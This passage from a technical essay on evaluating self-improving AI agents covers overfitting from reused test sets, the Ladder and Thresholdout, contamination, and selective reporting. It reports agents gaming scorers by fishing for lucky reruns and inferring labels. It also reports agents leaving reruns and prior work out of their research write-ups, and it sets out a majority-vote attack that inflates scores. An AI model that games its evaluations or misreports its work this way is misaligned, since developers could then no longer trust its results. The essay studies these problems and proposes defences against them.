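Across Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, SEAL did better than no gate in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. Those comparisons don't include the own-test gate, so they can't separate the effect of the audit from that of rollback. A developer with limited time should set up rollback first, since it needs no new test items. The outside audit can come next, in case the agent's own tests stop rejecting anything.

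An outside test also needs a sensible rule for accepting updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) examined a gate that accepts any update with a higher score on a fixed validation set. The agent had not written the test, but on average 45.59% of the updates the gate accepted were inferior. A gate that required statistical evidence reduced this to 2.78% and led to higher final scores.

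An average can also hide what an update breaks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions item by item. If an update fixes five items and breaks three, the average rises, but that could easily be luck. Eight fixes and no breakages would be convincing. With DeepSeek-V4 on a mathematics benchmark, the ordinary rule accepted edits that broke 36.5% of the items the agent could already solve. The item-by-item rule reduced this to zero and raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78.

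### Who can write the test instead

Taking authority away from an agent's own tests may barely reduce the number of tasks it solves. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts at the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers changed the prompt to encourage or discourage test writing, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant. The agents did not always follow the changed prompt, so the comparison understates any effect of testing. Their test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, so the agents seem to have used tests largely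 to see what the code was doing, which they could still do under a gate like SEAL.

A second agent could write the tests instead. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, this helps only if the second agent does not pick up the first one's misunderstanding, for instance by reading its code, reasoning or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that points the other way. It studied programs that have to keep working after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Some upgrades change results without causing an error. For example, Python's `sum()` now returns a more accurate number, which may not match totals already stored in a ledger. A gate that checked repairs to these programs only on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong ones. When the researchers added one unusual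 input based on the release notes, the figure fell to 6.5%. With three inputs written instead by a cheap model given only the release notes and the visible requirements, it was 7.0%.

The models that made the repairs also wrote their own tests beforehand. These tests reduced wrong releases in every model family, though not by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers later compared every pairing of test writer and repairer, the strongest model's tests worked best, and models were no worse at testing their own repairs than at testing one another's. This suggests that a test writer's ability can matter more than its independence, though the comparison was exploratory and covered only four model families.

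The source of the expected answers helps reconcile this result with the others. In the main experiments, the researchers obtained those answers by running the old program on the old version of the software. The models chose only the inputs, so a model that misunderstood the task could not build its misunderstanding into the expected answers. This fits *Coding Triangle*, where the excess nearly disappeared when the answers came from correct solutions. A developer could let the agent suggest test inputs while keeping control of the expected answers.

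The method needs an older version that is known to be right, so it is suitable for catching lost abilities but cannot supply the right answer to a problem that no earlier version could solve. It may also catch less as models improve. In a further experiment with complete programs, the unusual input reduced the share of wrong programs that got through from 51.7% to 11.4% for the small model gpt-oss-20b. The stronger GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

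For tasks with no earlier version, a model can write the whole checking program without seeing the work it will check. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave the model the task and the starting files but no attempted solution, reference answer or official test. They compared the checking program's verdicts with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

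Most of the errors were rejections of correct work. In an improvement loop, these are usually less harmful than wrong acceptances, since a rejected improvement can come back in a later round but an accepted fault becomes part of the next version. At 0.47, though, the rejections could be frequent enough to stall the search. The system suits tasks that would otherwise have no test, and a developer should check a sample of its verdicts by hand before letting it decide anything.

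Veritas also has a rule that the final state of the environment overrides the record of what an agent wrote when the two conflict. For example, an agent might write that it has cancelled a booking that is still in the database.

### Agents' reports on their own research

In research, the agent often describes its work in a paper or a summary of results. If a developer adopts the method based on the summary, the summary is serving as a test that the agent wrote for itself.

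*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows how misleading such summaries can be. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their methods with a recent human-designed one that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

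Neither agent came close to the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, the part of Sol's work that followed the task's rules achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups described their new mechanisms at length, though the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work the mechanisms were based on.

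Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader could have checked each statement, found nothing false, and still believed that the methods were new and effective. The researchers found the omissions by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts and the runs. They are unsure how much the agents meant to cheat and how much they were confused, but either way, a developer who relied on the summary would be misled.

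The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Astra had searched the code for the method's name but did not mention the method in its write-up.

With reruns, an accurate and complete record of attempts matters as much as the best score. The machine that schedules the training can log every run, including failures, and attach the total to the result. Claims of novelty are harder to check automatically, because someone has to compare the method with earlier work and remove each new component to see whether the score changes. Owen and Bye conclude that, for now, a person has to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the benefit of having the agent do it.

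## Limiting what repeated scoring reveals

Even if an evaluator runs on a separate machine and hides every item, its scores can reveal the answers. Suppose an agent changes its answer to one yes/no question, leaves the rest alone and resubmits. If the score goes up, the new answer is right. Recovering 1,000 labels this way takes about 1,000 submissions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a classical result that exact scores can reveal all n labels of a yes/no test faster, in roughly n/log n submissions. An agent can also inflate its score without working out any label for certain.

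### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes/no labels, and the attacker submits 500 lists of random guesses. A list gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25) ≈ 15.8 labels, or 1.58 percentage points. The attacker reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%, so a list that scored 48% would now score 52%. Blum and Hardt simply drop the low-scoring lists. The attacker's final submission is the majority vote of the 500 lists on each question.

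After the reversals, the average list is above 50% by the average size of a random deviation, which for a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations:

0.8 × 1.58 ≈ 1.26 points, so each vote is correct with probability 0.5126

On any one question, the expected number of correct votes is 500 × 0.5126 ≈ 256.3, with a standard deviation of 11.2. The majority is wrong only if the number falls below 250, which is 6.3/11.2 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. A normal variable stays above that point 71% of the time, so the final submission gets about 71% of the test right. On fresh questions, the majority gets 50%, because the lists have no connection to the answers.

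An attacker who just keeps the best of the 500 lists gains much less. The best of 500 random draws is about 3 standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.8 points here.

| Submissions | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 500 | 54.8% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 55.4% | 87% |

The attacker doesn't need to see the questions, because a rule that converts the text of any question into a random yes or no works just as well. The attack also doesn't look like cheating. Feldman and colleagues point out that its result is close to what common methods of combining models produce. An improvement loop does something similar when it tries many small changes, keeps those that score well and merges them.

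*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who wasn't trying to cheat. The data had 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out data.

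Repeated scoring reveals a test's answers more slowly when each question has more possible answers, so pass/fail and yes/no tests are the most exposed. Feldman and colleagues started from a good existing model and used repeated submissions to inflate its score on ImageNet, whose test has 50,000 images in 1,000 categories. With 5,000 submissions, their best attack raised the score by about three points.

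### How fast the error grows

Let n be the number of test items and k the number of submissions. If the developer fixes all k candidates before seeing any score, the largest gap between a test score and the true score grows like √(log k / n). If later candidates can depend on earlier scores, the gap can grow like √(k/n). In the table above, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions roughly doubles the gain from keeping the best list, but multiplies the gain from the majority vote by nine.

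A larger test helps, but slowly. The owner would need about 20,000 labels to hold the majority-vote attacker to a five-point gain with 500 submissions. Adding carefully chosen noise to every score reduces the worst-case error to about k^(1/4)/√n for k submissions and n labels, according to Feldman and colleagues. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can stay even mildly accurate on more than about n² adaptive queries. The Ladder and the reusable holdout get around this limit by giving less information than a score for every submission.

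### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm reports only the best score so far. The owner chooses a step size, η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test.
2. If it beats the best posted score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and post it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, post the old best score again.

Suppose the step is one point and the best posted score is 60. A submission that scores 60.7 gets the reply "60", and one that scores 62.3 gets "62". The majority-vote attacker now learns very little, because nearly all the replies just repeat the old score. Among 500 random lists, the expected number that set a new record is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500, or about seven, and the step size reduces it further.

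The posted score is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay close to the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it depends on the number of submissions only through the logarithm. The proof uses the fact that a score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times. This limits how many different sequences of replies an agent could see, and therefore how many candidates those replies could lead it to submit. The guarantee holds if the test is accurate for all of those candidates at once.

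The proof allows any strategy for choosing submissions, but it assumes that the items are drawn independently from the kind of task the owner cares about and that the score is an average over items. It also covers only the best submission, so an agent whose latest change made things worse doesn't learn by how much.

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 47,000 items to give 95% confidence that the posted score is within ten points of the truth, assuming 500 submissions and a step of five points. For a 1,000-item test, it guarantees nothing useful. The Ladder did better in simulations. Under a version of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, its error stayed within the range expected from chance, while ordinary scoring rapidly became less accurate.

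Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little damage to a ranking that is already reliable. For these tests they used a version that sets its own step size by requiring a new submission to beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them.

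Parallel agents can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test size the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If nine agents share their findings but each has its own Ladder, they could need nine times as many test items, so the owner should run one Ladder for the whole team.

### The reusable holdout

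Dwork and colleagues' method, called Thresholdout, lets an agent validate a large number of results as long as few of them are overfitted. The agent has a training set that it can use freely, and the evaluator has a holdout set. The owner sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget of B corrections. For each candidate, the evaluator does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on both sets.
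2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, plus a little random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a candidate scores 70 on the training set and 68 on the holdout. The evaluator returns 70, so the agent learns only that the two scores are close. If the next candidate scores 80 and 68, the evaluator returns a score near 68 and uses up one correction.

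The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true score until the correction budget B runs out. The number of holdout items needed, n, grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of B. An agent could therefore make exponentially many queries in n, provided that the number of corrections stays well below n². The proof assumes independent items, scores between 0 and 1 on each item, and no access to the holdout except through the algorithm.

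In the experiment with coin-flip labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy score. Its answers could still be off by as much as the four-point threshold, and Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires. The method suits a loop that has plenty of practice tasks resembling the hidden ones. If the agent fits the practice tasks too closely, as a strong optimizer tends to, most queries will need a correction and the correction budget will soon run out.

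### What one-bit replies buy

An acceptance gate that answers only "accept" or "reject", like the sealed gate that Guo and colleagues tested, reveals at most one bit per round. Ten rounds can produce at most 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of replies. If the agent's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to one final candidate, so the agent can end up with at most 1,024 different candidates.

For a single candidate chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its score on n items exceeds its true score by more than ε to exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of N candidates is at most N times as large, which is the union bound. Setting the result to 5% gives

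ε = √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

For a 1,000-item test, this gives the following margins.

| Replies before the final candidate | Possible sequences, N | Largest inflation, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.9 points |
| 10 accept/reject replies | 1,024 | 7.0 points |
| 10 scores in whole percentages | 101^10 | 15.7 points |
| 10 exact scores | 1,001^10 | 19.0 points |
| 100 accept/reject replies | 2^100 | 19.0 points |
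| 500 accept/reject replies | 2^500 | 41.8 points |
| 500 accept/reject replies, with at most 5 accepts | 2.6 × 10^11 | 12.1 points |

These are worst cases, and a typical search would do less damage. They still show that one-bit replies give much better protection in a short search than in a long one. The majority-vote attack uses only one bit per submission, which is whether the list scored above or below half.

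The last row shows that a long search is safer when nearly all the replies are the same, because the sequence then contains little information. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method therefore limits how many times the rarer reply can occur. A gate that requires a clear improvement over the current version has a similar effect, because most candidates fail it. SEAL's rule is more permissive, since it also accepts slightly worse candidates.

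### Reporting several scores at once

Evaluators often report a score for each category as well as a total. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, for example, Chen and colleagues gave the agents their score on each benchmark they were optimizing. The separate scores help an agent find its weaknesses, but they also give it more measures on which it can set a record.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the Ladder's advantage can disappear when leaderboard users can weight the criteria however they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for a given accuracy grows like log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the test size grows like √k, the same as for answering every adaptive query. This is true even if the leaderboard names only the approximate winner under each weighting and shows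 no scores.

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that used a random rule to choose which of two models answered each question. The attacker then took a majority vote among the rules that had scored well. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's total score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

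With task-by-task scores, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95.2% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. With total scores only, this happened in 48.5% of trials, so showing only records is not enough protection unless each new record must beat the last by a minimum amount. On one benchmark, HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced the rate to 8.4% for total scores but only to 66.8% for task-by-task scores. These attacks were designed to overfit and used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

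### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In an experiment that Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, agents could query a remote scoring service without limit. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, so the labels were yes/no, the kind that repeated scoring reveals fastest. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. For each set of predictions, the service returned the share of the performance gap recovered. The agents scored 0.97 on this measure, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers.

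Some agents used the scoring service to game their scores. They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. They also inferred the labels of a few uncertain test items from small differences between scores. Agents also exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data and ran the code they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks.

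The agents could query the test freely, so their ideas' performance on other tasks is better evidence than their test scores. The researchers applied two of the best ideas from the chat task to mathematics and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code.

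The trial on Anthropic's production system used Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested there the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 in the search. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of reading its preferences.

The 0.94 in mathematics is hard to explain by lucky scores on the chat test, since luck on one set of items would not carry over to another. The weaker results in code and on Sonnet 4 suggest a different problem, that the ideas depend on features of particular datasets and models. Limiting what the scoring service reveals would not solve that problem, and fresh chat items from the same sources might not expose it.

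Wen and colleagues also found that capping submissions suppressed the gaming only at very tight limits, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of research. At any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. Under the √(k/n) formula, the benefit should be more gradual. In the 1,000-label example, cutting submissions from 500 to 125 lowers the majority-vote score from 71% to 61%.

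The two results are compatible, because Wen and colleagues describe whether the tricks appeared but not how much each cap reduced the inflation. The simple formula also describes an attacker who knows nothing. An agent with a good model can concentrate on the items it is unsure about, and Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only those items as n. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are a toss-up for the agent. Ten submissions aimed at those items could raise the number it gets right from 25 to about 32, which would add 0.7 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The study's measure would magnify this small gain. If the weak teacher and the fully trained student were ten points apart, the gain would add 0.07 to the share of the gap recovered.

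Some of the tricks also don't need scores. An agent that runs the code to find out whether it works doesn't need to query the service, so a cap on queries can't prevent this.

### Choices for the owner

A cap of ten submissions would leave a long search with almost no feedback. The owner can solve this by letting the agents query a practice test freely and capping only their submissions to a separate hidden test. The practice scores will become inflated, but this matters little if no important decision depends on them. The cap should cover the whole team, including the staff who choose the next experiment, because team members share what they learn.

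Coarser scores help only if they are very coarse. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt show that the majority-vote attack works even when the error in each score is as large as 1/√n, or about three percentage points for 1,000 items. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage would therefore not stop the attack, though replying only "accept" or "reject" against a high threshold would make it much harder.

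Noise has to be similarly large. If the evaluator draws new noise each time, an agent can resubmit the same model and average out the noise, or keep resubmitting until it gets a lucky score. Resubmission was the most common form of cheating that Chen and colleagues detected. The evaluator can store the first score for each model and return it whenever the agent resubmits that model. An agent could get around this with trivial changes to the model, so every submission should still count towards the cap.

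Delaying the release of scores gives the agents fewer chances to react to them, but it helps little unless the owner also scores each round on unused test items. If the owner released all 500 scores together, the majority-vote attack would work just as well, because only its final submission depends on them. Blum and Hardt cite a method that splits the test so that each round uses new items. Its error grows like √(r log k / n), where r is the number of rounds in which new submissions depend on earlier scores.

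The strongest protection is a second test that the owner uses only for the final decision. Kaggle ranks contestants publicly on one part of its data during a contest, then decides the final ranking on a separate test set used only once (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019). An owner can do this without any of the algorithms above. If the owner scores a fixed shortlist of five candidates on 1,000 unused items, the same union bound gives 95% confidence that the winner's score is inflated by less than 4.8 points, however many times the agents queried the earlier test.

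In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version for systems that search for better prompts or programs. They freeze the shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly split a separate pool of items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores ten points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to the shortlist's average score. An owner who plans to release only the winner needs the winner's own score on unused items instead.

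A test used to choose between finalists also can no longer serve as an independent check on the winner. For two of their further checks, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the highest score on the held-out benchmark. They therefore treated that benchmark as validation data and used the Petri audit, which had played no part in the choice, as the test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets so that an old one can become a validation set after each round. A final test also becomes less independent when a candidate fails it and the developer submits another. After ten such failures, the margin on a 1,000-item test could rise from 3.9 points to as much as 7.

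## Checking whether a rising score is real

Fresh test items can show how much of a system's improvement was real. Suppose an improvement loop raises an agent's score from 60% to 75%. The developer then runs both the starting and final versions on items that nobody has used before.

| | Used test | Fresh test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Final version | 75 | 68 | 7 |
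| Gain | 15 | 13 | |

The final version does seven points worse on the fresh test, and the starting version does five points worse. The loop had no part in the starting version's drop, so only the remaining two points could be overfitting caused by the loop. If each test has 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is about three points, so even those two points may be chance. A developer can make this comparison only if the starting version still runs.

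### Four causes of a gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap between two test scores into three parts. Let A be a system's score on a test, and T the score it would get on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind:

A(used) − A(fresh) = [A(used) − T(used)] + [T(used) − T(fresh)] + [T(fresh) − A(fresh)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the used test overstates the system's performance. The middle bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of item, and the last is sampling error, which shrinks as the fresh test grows. Apart from chance, three things can increase the first bracket: adaptive overfitting, test items in the training data, and selective reporting, in which a developer publishes only the best of several results. A shift in difficulty is a fourth possible cause of a gap between the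 two scores, and each cause leaves different evidence.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | The gap grows with the number of scored attempts, and the starting version has little or none |
| Test items in the training data | The gap is there at the first attempt, and the model can recite items or solutions |
| Shift in difficulty | Systems that had no contact with the used test also score lower on the fresh one |
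| Selective reporting | The developer scored more versions than it published, and the published score falls when someone scores the same version again |

### Harder items in ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had spent about ten years tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took the images from the original sources and had people check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran models from across the decade on the new sets.

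Every model did worse. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress. If the cause had been adaptive overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. The newest models lost the least. A straight line fits the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

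ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, when scores rose from 90% to 95% on the old test, they rose from about 79% to 88% on the new one. The models' rankings barely changed, so someone using the old test to choose between two models would usually have chosen the better one.

Recht and colleagues traced the drop to the choice of images. They showed candidate images to paid workers and recorded each image's selection rate, the share of workers who matched it to its category. From the same pool they built three ImageNet test sets, all with correct labels. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that most closely matched the original selection rates, 3.2 points lower on a set with a higher minimum rate, and 2.1 points higher on the set of images that workers chose most often. So a detail of the selection procedure could move scores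 by about 14 points.

The new CIFAR-10 images were not noticeably harder for people, so people comparing two tests may miss a shift that affects a model's score. The slopes above 1 also complicate the worked example at the start of this section. If stronger systems' scores normally drop less on harder items, a final version whose score drops as much as the starting version's may already be somewhat overfitted.

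The study leaves open the possibility that reusing the test inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since the lines would look the same either way. Ruling this out requires fresh items that differ from the used ones only by chance.

### Adaptive overfitting on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests meet that condition because the site usually divides the test items at random between the public ranking and the final one. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and final scores across 120 contests, looking most closely at the 34 scored on plain accuracy.

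The busiest of these contests had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items. With that many submissions to a yes/no test of that size, the majority-vote attack described earlier could raise the score of random guesses from 50% to about 62%. In the actual contest, public and private scores were almost the same. Across the contests scored by accuracy, most average differences between public and private scores were within two points of zero and were as likely to be negative as positive.

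Five contests had larger gaps, and each had a flawed test. One did not split its items at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test with 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

Some overfitting did show up on closer analysis. Among the top 10% of submissions in one popular contest, public scores were about one point too high. Gaps larger than chance would produce were also more common among the top submissions than among teams' first attempts, as adaptive overfitting should cause.

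A single team can do worse than the average suggests. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on particle-physics data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the private one. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

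### Why people overfitted so little

These gaps are far smaller than the √(k/n) worst case, partly because people don't search the way it assumes. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers behave as if the Ladder were in force, because they build on results that beat the record and ignore the rest. Recht and colleagues add that researchers choose from a narrow range of models, nearly all trained by similar methods on the same data. That would make it hard to produce a model that did well on the test set only by luck.

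Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how narrow the range is by comparing 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counting the images that both got right or both got wrong. On average, these made up 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected from the models' accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated.

Luck affects the difference between two models' scores less when the models are similar, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If these items are a share d of n test items, the standard deviation of the score difference is at most √(d/n). With 1,000 items, that limit is about 1.9 points when d is 38% and 1.2 points when d is 15%. Mania and colleagues calculate that the similarity they observed lets a test owner score about four times as many ImageNet models with the same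 accuracy, provided the models are chosen in advance.

Feldman and colleagues showed that the number of possible answers also matters. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects. Most of these effects reflect how people happened to work, so they could disappear when something other than a person does the searching.

### Test items in the training data

Language models may have seen benchmark problems in training, since their training text comes from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people to match the popular benchmark GSM8k.

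Three checks looked for a difference in difficulty between the old problems and the new ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. The third check is more informative because people may not notice what is hard for a model. Two language models released before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets, but both were weak, so their scores could not have dropped much even if the new problems were harder.

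Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at nearly every size. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8k, as one would expect if they had partly memorized it. The correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization probably explains only some of the gap.

The strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had also seen the old problems but could reason well enough to solve them without that help. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a clear drop in score, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the overfitted models could reason. Phi-2, for example, still solved more than half of the new problems.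 This kind of arithmetic no longer distinguishes between leading models, which now handle it robustly according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest on school problems with changed numbers.

The retest also shows how to count fresh items when many are variants of the same problem. Its 1,000 questions were ten variants each of 100 problems, and a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others. Its error bars therefore come from resampling the 100 problems. Treating the questions as 1,000 independent items would have made the result look more precise than it was.

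### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its credibility. This set of 500 bug reports guided both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues. OpenAI created it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the report didn't describe.

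About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A system that solves every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model may solve some flawed tasks by lucky guesses, but a score well above 84% suggests that it has information about the tests that it could not have worked out from the tasks.

OpenAI's other reason is that models do know such things. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for remembered details, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some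 tasks.

This is direct evidence of contamination in models from three developers. It doesn't show how many points contamination added to the models' scores, because OpenAI did not compare their scores on the benchmark with their scores on matched fresh tasks. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software work therefore goes further than its evidence. At the time, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it also found contamination, though less often and in milder forms.

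When the language model stays fixed, a contaminated benchmark inflates the score more than the gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same model throughout, so anything the model remembered from the benchmark was already helping the first agent. Memory could explain part of the rise from 20% to 50% only if later agents were better at getting the model to recall those items. If a loop retrains the model, contamination can inflate the gain too, because each round may add test items to the training data.

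### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. The questions keep changing, so they are hard to memorize. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could still inflate their ratings by choosing which results to publish. A handful of companies tested several private variants of a model, 27 in one case, and could withdraw the scores they didn't like.

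A company that tests many variants and reports only the best score has an advantage over one that tests a single model, through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good, the best result will be about two standard errors above their true rating. With a 95% interval of ±20 points around each rating, the winner would look about 20 points better than it is. Selective reporting differs from adaptive overfitting in that it can inflate the result even if nobody uses the scores to design the next variant.

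LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues had suggested gains of 100 points or more, but LMArena says that figure came from a simulation in which they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons against an equal opponent. It adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

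LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, as long as the model keeps collecting them and readers wait. It conceded part of the point by promising that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes won't correct the rating of a variant that won because it suited voters' tastes, since the new voters have the same tastes. The reply also doesn't help much with fixed benchmarks, which get no new votes. Readers of a benchmark score need to know how many versions the developer scored, and Epoch AI's agents left out or played down that number in their write-ups.

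### Agents that gain only on the visible test

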